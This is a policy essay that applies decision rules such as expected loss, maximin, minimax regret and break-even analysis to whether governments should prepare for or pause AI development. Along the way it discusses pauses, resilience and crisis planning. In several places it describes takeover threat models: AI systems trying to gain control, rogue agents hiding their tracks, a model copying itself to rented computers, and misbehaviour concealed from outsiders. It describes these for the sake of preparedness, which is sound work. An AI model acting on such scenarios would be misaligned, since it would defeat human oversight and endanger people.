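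Suppose a government can let AI companies continue as they are, prepare for trouble and keep the ability to stop them, or make them pause for a year. The danger is either real or not. If it is real, continuing leads to an irreversible loss of control within the year. The table gives the losses in arbitrary units.

| Option | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
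| Prepare | 400 | 5 |
| Pause | 100 | 50 |

On one reading of these numbers, preparing means a loss of 5 units and a pause means a loss of 50, but when the danger is real, preparing fails about 40% of the time and a pause fails 5% of the time. Nobody has measured such losses for AI, so the example is useful for seeing how the rules work, but not for deciding which policy is right.

### Expected loss

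The expected loss of an option is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added together. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected losses are:

Continue: 1,000p

Prepare: 400p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 395p

Pause: 100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p

The break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have the same expected loss. For continuing and preparing, 1,000p = 5 + 395p, so p = 5/605, or about 0.8%. For preparing and pausing, 5 + 395p = 50 + 50p, so p = 45/345, or about 13%. The government should therefore continue if p is below 0.8%, prepare if it is between 0.8% and 13%, and pause if it is higher. At 4%, for example, the expected losses are 40 for continuing, 20.8 for preparing and 52 for pausing.

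People who disagree about the risk may therefore agree about what to do. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both prepare. But the two imaginary forecasters with estimates of 3% and 0.03% would disagree about whether to prepare, because the 0.8% threshold lies between their estimates. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis to regulators who know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without waiting for a more precise estimate.

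In the formula, p should be the risk if the companies continue. Christiano's 4% is too low to use here because it already includes a guess about how people will respond. His November estimate of significantly more than 10% if nobody slows down is closer to the right value, and it falls near the boundary between preparing and pausing.

The usual defence of expected value is that it works best in the long run. An insurer who uses it for thousands of separate policies will almost certainly do better than one who doesn't, but this defence doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once. The other defence, which the statistician L. J. Savage developed in the 1950s, starts from conditions that consistent preferences should meet. Anyone whose preferences meet them will choose as if they had assigned a probability to every event and were maximising expected utility. Utility measures how much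 an outcome matters, so a person can treat everyone dying as far more than twice as bad as half of humanity dying.

One of these conditions, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that if preferring an outcome just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, since we have to choose. If it means judging that outcome to be better, some people may have no view on how the two compare, and completeness would fail. An official who has to compare a bloodless takeover with a billion deaths could easily have no such view.

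We can also use expected loss to calculate the value of further information. Suppose the risk is 4% and the official could learn whether the danger was real before choosing. She would pause if it was and continue if it wasn't, so her expected loss would be 0.04 × 100, or 4. Without the information, her best option has an expected loss of 20.8. Certainty would therefore be worth up to 16.8 units, more than three times the cost of preparing. No real inquiry can provide certainty, and the danger may arrive while the official waits for the results.

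### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Under the maximin rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the example are 1,000, 400 and 100, and pausing has the smallest, so under this rule the government should pause. The rule ignores probabilities, so the answer is the same whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Nobody could live by maximin all the time. People could not cross a road to buy lunch, because they might be killed, which is much worse than going hungry until dinner.

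Defenders of the maximin rule therefore restrict it to special cases. The philosopher John Rawls said it makes sense under three conditions: we can't assign reliable probabilities, we care very little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes we can hardly accept. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core precautionary principle" for public policy. In Gardiner's example, as Sunstein retells it, one option will either win you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, you should take the second.

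Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. According to Hopster, this is the only point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. The requirement stops us from spending money on absurd threats, such as a dropped pencil destroying the world. But it also makes the decision depend on probability again, because we have to decide how unlikely a threat must be before we call it unrealistic.

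Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, accepts a limited version. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when neither option offers hugely greater gains, and when following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. AI may fail the second and third tests, since preventing its worst cases could also mean losing great improvements in health, safety and income. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he names AI as a possible example. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from an earlier version of his principle that governments may regulate AI to reduce existential risk without conclusive evidence of the danger. That conclusion is fairly modest, because "regulate" could mean anything from a reporting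 duty to a ban.

AI probably doesn't meet Rawls's first condition either. Sunstein distinguishes complete ignorance of a probability, which he thinks is fairly rare, from "bounded uncertainty", in which we know only that the probability lies within some range. An official who is confident that the risk is between 0.01% and 10% isn't completely ignorant, and using maximin would mean ignoring what she knows. But Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

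*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for deciding pessimistically. We may be unable to assign sharp probabilities, or we may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when we know exactly how likely they are. People with the second attitude would want more protection than expected loss alone would justify, even if every forecaster agreed that the probability was 4%.

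### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed a rule for people who have no probabilities, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. If the danger is real, the best option is to pause and lose 100, so continuing has a regret of 900.

| Option | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
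|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Prepare | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| Pause | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The government should pause, as under maximin, but for a different reason. Regret counts only the part of a loss that depends on the choice, whereas maximin also counts losses that nobody could have avoided. Suppose that if AI turns out to be harmless, it also disappoints investors and causes a stock market crash, which adds 2,000 to every loss in the last column of the original table. The worst losses become 2,000 for continuing, 2,005 for preparing and 2,050 for pausing, so maximin now favours continuing. But the crash happens whatever the government does, so it should not affect the choice, and it leaves the regrets unchanged.

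The economist Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that governments can make reasonable decisions without first picking one of the many theories that fit the evidence. He calls contradictory predictions that people derive from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's confident dismissal are an example. An official who uses minimax regret doesn't have to decide which of the two is right.

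She does have to list everything that might be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns". Our example includes only two possibilities and leaves out the possibility that a pause itself leads to disaster.

Minimax regret also has the defect that adding an option the government won't take can change which option it should choose. Suppose we add a fourth option, speeding up, which gains 300 if there is no danger and loses 1,000 if there is. Every other option now has 300 more regret when there is no danger, because the government could have had that gain. The largest regrets become 900 for continuing, 305 for preparing, 350 for pausing and 900 for speeding up. Under the rule, the government should now prepare instead of pausing. As *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*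 notes, this violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions that the mathematician John Milnor proposed for a rational rule. A lobbyist could therefore defeat a pause by getting an extreme alternative onto the agenda.

### Sets of probabilities

Minimizing expected loss requires a single probability, while maximin and minimax regret use none. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed an intermediate rule. The decision maker starts with a set of probabilities she considers reasonable, calculates each option's expected utility under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest result or, in terms of losses, by its highest expected loss.

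The rule explains a common preference. Suppose you win $100 if you guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The first urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first urn, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second. If the second urn might contain no red balls, the lowest expected value of betting on red is zero, compared with $50 for the first urn.

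Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose this way. The most distinctive condition is a preference for hedging. If you think that betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn are equally good, then tossing a coin to decide which bet to make should seem at least as good as either, because the coin guarantees you a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

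If the official considers every risk from 0.1% to 10% reasonable, the highest expected losses are 100 for continuing, 44.5 for preparing and 55 for pausing, so she should prepare. If she extends the range to 20%, the highest expected losses become 200, 84 and 60, so she should pause. With a range from zero to 100%, the rule gives the same answer as maximin, and with a single probability it is the same as minimizing expected loss.

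This rule suits a disputed risk better than the others because it uses what people know without assuming that they know more. Its weakness is that only the top of the range matters in this example, so whoever persuades the official to take the most alarming estimate seriously determines the policy. She therefore needs grounds other than size for including each estimate, such as whether the forecaster has described a mechanism that survived criticism.

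### Changing one number

The answers depend on the losses at least as much as on the rule. If the loss from pausing when there is no danger is 100 instead of 50, the probability of danger above which pausing has a lower expected loss than preparing rises from 13% to 24%. If that loss is 350, perhaps because AI would have cured several diseases that year, the threshold rises to 345/645, or about 53%. The largest regret from pausing also rises to 350, which is more than the 300 from preparing, but the worst loss from pausing is still smaller than the 400 from preparing.

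| Rule | Pause costs 50 if there is no danger | Pause costs 350 if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 4% risk | Prepare | Prepare |
| Expected loss, 20% risk | Pause | Prepare |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, 0.1% to 10% | Prepare | Prepare |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Prepare |
| Maximin | Pause | Pause |

Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about a pause because they have different estimates of how much good AI would do in a year.

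### How much is a smaller risk worth?

American government agencies already put a price on reducing the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. The United States has about 330 million people, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, that is worth about $3.3 trillion. This figure leaves out the rest of the world and all future generations.

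This comes to $10,000 for every American, including children. Many families could not afford that, and the $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks, such as how much extra pay to demand for a dangerous job. The $3.3 trillion is therefore probably more than Americans would pay, though even a tenth of it would be $330 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the same kind of calculation more cautiously. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at only $7 million and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, as if all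 the benefits came at the end. The remaining benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which would go to Americans alive today.

The two philosophers use this result to argue against relying on longtermism, the view that we should care greatly about people who may live in the far future. If the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments now do.

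Their case for spending on AI in particular is indirect. Most of the money in their programme would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. They also defend the 0.1 points only as a low estimate of what the whole programme would plausibly achieve. By their figures, though, the AI part would be worth $10 billion if it reduced the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. It is hard to be confident that $10 billion of competent safety research would achieve less than that.

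The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, arrives at far larger sums. He begins with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. In his model, AI carries a single risk of extinction that arrives after a period of years, and spending reduces it:

risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. Jones's main case has a 1% risk over ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations,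 the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them.

These recommendations look much too high given Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a whole year's output reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but it costs about $85,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than later ones, but even they return less than half of what they cost. The draft model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as though it were one. Jones's simpler argument still holds. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, so spending 1% of output for a year (about $850 each) would be worthwhile, even for selfish people, if it reduced the risk by more than 0.0085 percentage points.

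### Would the measures work?

All these calculations assume that we know how much a measure reduces the risk, which can be as uncertain as the risk itself. If a pause fails 50% of the time instead of 5%, its loss when the danger is real rises from 100 to 550. Preparing then has a lower expected loss than pausing at every probability, and maximin and minimax regret also switch to preparing.

A pause could fail by only postponing the danger. If researchers learn nothing during the year, the companies restart with the same systems and the same risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this and finds that a pause's effect depends on when it starts and how productive safety research is. In the model, an extra month of pausing lowers the total risk only if the safety knowledge gained reduces risk by more than the month itself adds.

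A pause could also fail because a rival country carries on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the probability of catastrophe above which pausing is in a country's own interest, because the expected loss from an unaligned superintelligence outweighs what the country hopes to win. In the model, two countries that are nearly level may both prefer to pause, but a country that is far behind may still want to race after the leader has stopped. The thresholds depend on how much governments value winning, which outsiders can only guess.

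The best reply to this objection is to calculate how much of the risk preparation must remove to be worthwhile, as well as how probable the loss must be. With a 4% risk, continuing has an expected loss of 40 and preparing costs 5, so preparation is worthwhile if it removes more than one eighth of the risk. A critic who says that preparation might not work has to argue that it would remove less than that. The same calculation counts against a pause, which would cost 50 to prevent an expected loss of 40 even if it never failed.

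### Delay also costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they could expect 1,400, because they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

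But the 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and governments could also wait. When Bostrom models delay, he generally finds it best to go ahead at once if the initial risk is low, while the best delay is usually a few years if the risk is high. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

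A rough version of the calculation supports a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would save nearly all of those people, a one-year delay benefits people now alive if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce a 10% risk to 9% should therefore support the delay, even on Bostrom's generous assumptions about medicine.

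There is some reason to doubt those assumptions. A superintelligence would have to test treatments on human bodies, which takes time, and it might never find a cure for ageing. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose nothing from a short delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct. His paper mostly supports acceleration, which Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Like Bostrom, Jones found in an earlier model that large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced ordinary deaths. *'The AI Dilemma'* extends that work and shows that the case for taking such risks weakens once people can pause to work on safety or get economic growth without advanced AI.

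### Can precaution forbid everything?

The strongest versions of the precautionary principle require us to avoid any action that might cause serious harm. Sunstein (2002) objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that such a principle gives no direction, because precautions can cause serious harm too. For example, a pause in AI development might give the lead to a less careful country, or delay a vaccine during a pandemic. The principle would therefore forbid a government from pausing as well as from continuing or doing nothing.

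Maximin has the same problem. If all three options in our example could conceivably end in a loss of 1,000, their worst outcomes are equal and the rule can't rank them. We can then rank them only by asking which route to disaster is more plausible, as in Hansson's test of alternative effects, and that means using rough probabilities again.

Weaker versions of the precautionary principle avoid paralysis. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, so a government that follows it must also consider the costs of the precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single principle, even Gardiner's, can replace the varied practices that careful people use in different situations.

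*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) offers a more useful principle for harm that is permanent but poorly understood. Regulators should buy an option, which means paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. In our example, preparing is such an option. It costs a tenth as much as a pause when there is no danger, and most of its value comes from being able to stop if evidence of danger grows. The option is worthless if that evidence arrives too late to prevent the harm.

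### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Sceptics sometimes say that people who worry about unlikely catastrophes have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you pay him. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at about one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, which is worth much more than the ten livres in the wallet, so a strict believer in expected value should hand it over. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more days.

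Unlike Pascal's famous wager about God, the story involves no infinite rewards, so we can't blame the result on the oddities of infinity. Philosophers have several replies:

- Some accept the conclusion, and say that it only seems absurd because we can't picture such large numbers.
- Others put an upper limit on utility, so that beyond some point more happy days add almost nothing. Someone close to the limit would then have little reason to care about even enormous improvements.
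- Others ignore probabilities below some threshold. Any threshold is arbitrary, and we could make a serious risk disappear by dividing it into a million tiny ones.
- Others argue that a larger promise is less believable, so the probability should fall at least as fast as the reward grows.
- A last group points out that keeping the wallet might, with equally tiny probability, bring an equally vast reward, so the two cancel out.

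None of these replies gives us a reason to ignore a 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A probability threshold high enough to exclude the first risk would also exclude the second, which would imply that people should stop wearing seat belts. A 1% risk can also matter without astronomical stakes, since a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive means 82 million expected deaths.

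At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 0.008, and at $10 million each, removing the risk is worth only $82,000 to the whole world. To justify a precaution that cost $1 trillion, someone would have to claim that about 100 quadrillion lives were at stake, which they could do only by counting vast numbers of future people. Their argument would then closely resemble the mugger's. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who argues this way, asking for a free pint on the grounds that it might, with infinitesimal probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

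Even when the risk of extinction is not tiny, one researcher or donor will almost certainly not determine whether humanity survives. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but we don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging, because millions of votes together do decide the result.

### The dismal theorem

Expected loss can be infinite even when very large losses are very unlikely. Suppose a loss of 10 units has a probability of one in ten, a loss of 100 has one in a hundred, a loss of 1,000 has one in a thousand, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) presented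 a result called the dismal theorem. He showed that uncertainty about how a system works can fatten the tail, even after we have learned from the available data. Under some conditions, the expected loss from a rare catastrophe then has no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem depends on limited conditions that often do not hold. One is that people would pay without limit to avoid losing everything. In his example, reported in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, this would mean the world should spend $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody behaves that way. Even if the asteroid would kill everyone, removing the risk would be worth only about $820,000 at $10 million a life. According to Dethier, the two economists disagree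 less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should take into account.

For AI, the theorem matters only if we treat extinction as infinitely bad. If we count only the people now alive and put a finite value on each life, the largest possible loss is finite, and the expected loss can't exceed it. The fat tail still matters, because a small error in the probability of the worst outcome can change the expected loss more than anything we learn about milder outcomes.

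## Which measures make sense when the danger may be a year away?

Every safety measure takes time to work. When the danger may be a year away, a mediocre measure that works next month can do more good than an excellent one that works next autumn. Suppose the risk falls evenly across the twelve months, and a measure removes a share e of it once it starts working, after L months. The year's risk then falls by this fraction:

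e × (12 − L) / 12

A measure that halves the risk after two months cuts the year's total by 42%, while one that removes 90% of the risk after nine months cuts it by only 22.5%. A measure that takes two years does not reduce this year's risk, however effective it is.

In the shortest version of Christiano's timetable, AI takes over all AI research at the end of month four, and AI systems can try to gain control after month ten. A measure has to be ready before the step it is meant to block, so limits on automated research have to apply by month four and a plan for disconnecting a hostile system has to be ready by month ten. The latest date to start work is that deadline minus the time the measure takes to prepare. If a law on automated research takes six months to pass, legislators should have started two months before the year began. If officials need three months to prepare a disconnection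 plan, they can start as late as month seven.

Slow measures are still worth starting. Christiano's figures imply a risk of about 5.9% in each of the second and third years. A measure that takes two years to put in place would protect people during the third year if a government started it today, but not if the government first waited a year to see whether it was needed.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

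Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants an AI pause now because he expects several basic debates about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses this figure to convey that the debates remain open and doesn't claim that it is precise. His argument doesn't need a high risk for the coming year, since he thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

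In a June interview with Tom Reed, Irving predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, which is why he expects the debates to stay open. Today's evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, so a safety method that works on them may fail on their successors, and nobody can test it on those successors until they exist.

The opposing argument is that it is worth waiting for more information before taking action that is expensive and hard to undo. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would be very hard to undo because rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost their enthusiasm. A pause meant to last a year might then delay AI's benefits by decades.

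This is a serious worry about a long pause, but short interruptions seem to do little damage. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, five months after the American government forced it to withdraw its two best models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay in training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors panicked.

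The two sides also have less to disagree about if a government can prepare while it waits for certainty. In the earlier invented example, at a 4% risk, the expected losses were 40 for continuing as usual, 20.8 for preparing and 4 for acting on certain knowledge. Suppose these losses build up evenly over the year. Continuing as usual until certainty arrives then has lower expected losses than preparing all year without learning anything, but only if certainty arrives within about five and a half months. Preparing until certainty arrives has lower expected losses whenever in the year it arrives.

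The remaining disagreement is about whether useful evidence will arrive in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk, expect AI's dangers to become visible gradually. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they point out that this summer's rogue agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. They also now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

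That is good evidence against the strongest form of Irving's claim, because positions in some disputes evidently do change before a catastrophe. But these disputes were about what AI can do and how careful companies are. Incompetent agents leave evidence that competent ones might not, so the summer's incidents can't show that a system able to take over would reveal itself first. Irving is probably right that waiting won't do much to settle that question.

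### Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments usually plan for disasters by ranking them by likelihood and harm and preparing for those ranked highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act". They give the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans had not allowed for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they could with COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. When experts' estimates of a danger's likelihood differ by orders of magnitude, some can fall above that probability cutoff and others below it.

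Decision making under deep uncertainty is an alternative that doesn't begin with a forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a version called robust decision making, in which planners list their options, test each one in many different futures and look for those in which it fails. They then change the plan to cover the failures and test it again.

To illustrate the steps, suppose the danger is real, but a government doesn't know three things: whether AI research will become automated within the year, whether the other companies in the country will stop if one does, and whether AI systems will misbehave visibly before they can take over. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible futures.

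- If the government waits for a visible warning and only then starts drafting a law, it fails in six futures. The law comes too late in the four where automation happens within the year, and no warning comes in two of the others.
- If one company pauses and the government does nothing, the plan fails in the four futures where the other companies carry on.
- If the government already has the legal power to stop every company, and uses it at the first warning, it fails in the four futures without a warning.
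- If one company pauses *and* the government has its powers ready, the plan fails in only two futures, where the other companies carry on and there is no warning.

We can't turn these counts into probabilities, because the eight futures may not be equally likely. But we can use the exercise to identify what could still defeat the plan. Here it is misbehaviour that nobody outside the companies can see, which is a good reason to put independent evaluators inside them. Planners would then add more unknowns, such as whether foreign companies stop and whether the danger is real. Even the best of these plans would fail if a foreign company carried on, and the pause would be a pure loss if AI turned out to be harmless.

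Such plans need triggers, which are observations that the parties agree in advance will set off a stated response. AI companies have voluntarily adopted some, called if-then commitments, under which a company takes specified precautions if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when the ability will appear. But Mengesha and colleagues find that thresholds differ substantially between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

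Anthropic's commitments illustrate the last problem. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment in form, but the condition is a change in the company's beliefs, which no outsider can observe. A useful trigger would be a specified test result, judged by someone outside the company.

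### Preparing for a crisis

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same approach to governments. Officials can ask who would detect an unreleased AI model that had copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let them make the computers' owner switch the machines off. They don't need to know how likely this scenario is to ask these questions. If nobody can answer, the government has found a gap it can start to close the same week.

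The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied three features of each to cover a wide range of scenarios rather than the most likely ones. For each scenario, they judged whether a given government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

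They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and gave the ratings themselves, so the results are mainly a demonstration. Two results are still worth testing properly. Most of the decision rules they tried ranked much the same capabilities highest, especially mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this holds, governments could start on these capabilities before they agree on the risk or on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%.

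The other result is that existing agencies could handle parts of a biological attack or a cyberattack but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. If each had a 90% chance of being ready, and these chances were independent, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 28%. Partial preparation may therefore provide much less protection against a loss of control than against the other crises.

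### Defences that work whatever the cause

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into defending whatever an AI might attack. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In their new essay, they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They want governments to identify specific dangers and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks the most urgent, because agents can carry them out without human help, but think biological weapons and military AI also need attention. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies are run.

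This policy has large advantages when time may be short. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from criminals and foreign spies as well as from rogue AI agents, so the money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be harmless. People can also adopt the policy without first settling the probability of extinction. Some defences take only weeks, though replacing old equipment or building vaccine factories takes years.

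Resilience is weakest against irreversible loss of control. Defenders can protect a list of targets only if they can guess what belongs on it, and a system much more capable than they are might find one they left off. Liability is also limited, because it deters a company from taking risks only up to the value of what the company owns, and after a takeover there might be no court to sue in. Resilience therefore works very well against an attack that kills a million people, but only partly against the risk that Christiano puts at 4%.

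### How quickly can a government act?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and to be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

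The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

The government took a leading AI model away from the public within hours and gave it back within three weeks, which is evidence against the claim that governments are too slow to matter within a year. But officials used an export law that happened to be available, and it fit the danger poorly. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not bar Anthropic from training new ones, although in Christiano's account the danger develops inside the company. If Anthropic is right, the government also acted on weak evidence without explaining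 it, which won't make companies more willing to cooperate next time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has moved more slowly. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, it will have taken three months to hire auditors and four to set the standards they audit against. The audits will take longer. This is quick for a voluntary agreement among competitors, but it uses up much of a twelve-month horizon.

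### Slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies coordinate limits on the speed of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now that they can learn more, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

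His second essay, published on 30 November, suggests provisions for a law. One is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to help build the next one. This would directly slow the loop at the centre of Christiano's account.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

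| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay in training one new model, with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days (*Lifland thinks this slightly too low*) |

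The last figure is compatible with Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial", which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind, but it hardly delays dangerous AI, because the company's researchers and their AI assistants keep working in the meantime.

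Even a two-month delay would use up all the slack in the shortest version of Christiano's timetable and move a takeover to the very end of the year or just after it. A one-year target can therefore mislead, because a government could report a much lower risk for the year simply by moving the danger to month thirteen. The delay protects people only if researchers or officials use it to make the later months safer.

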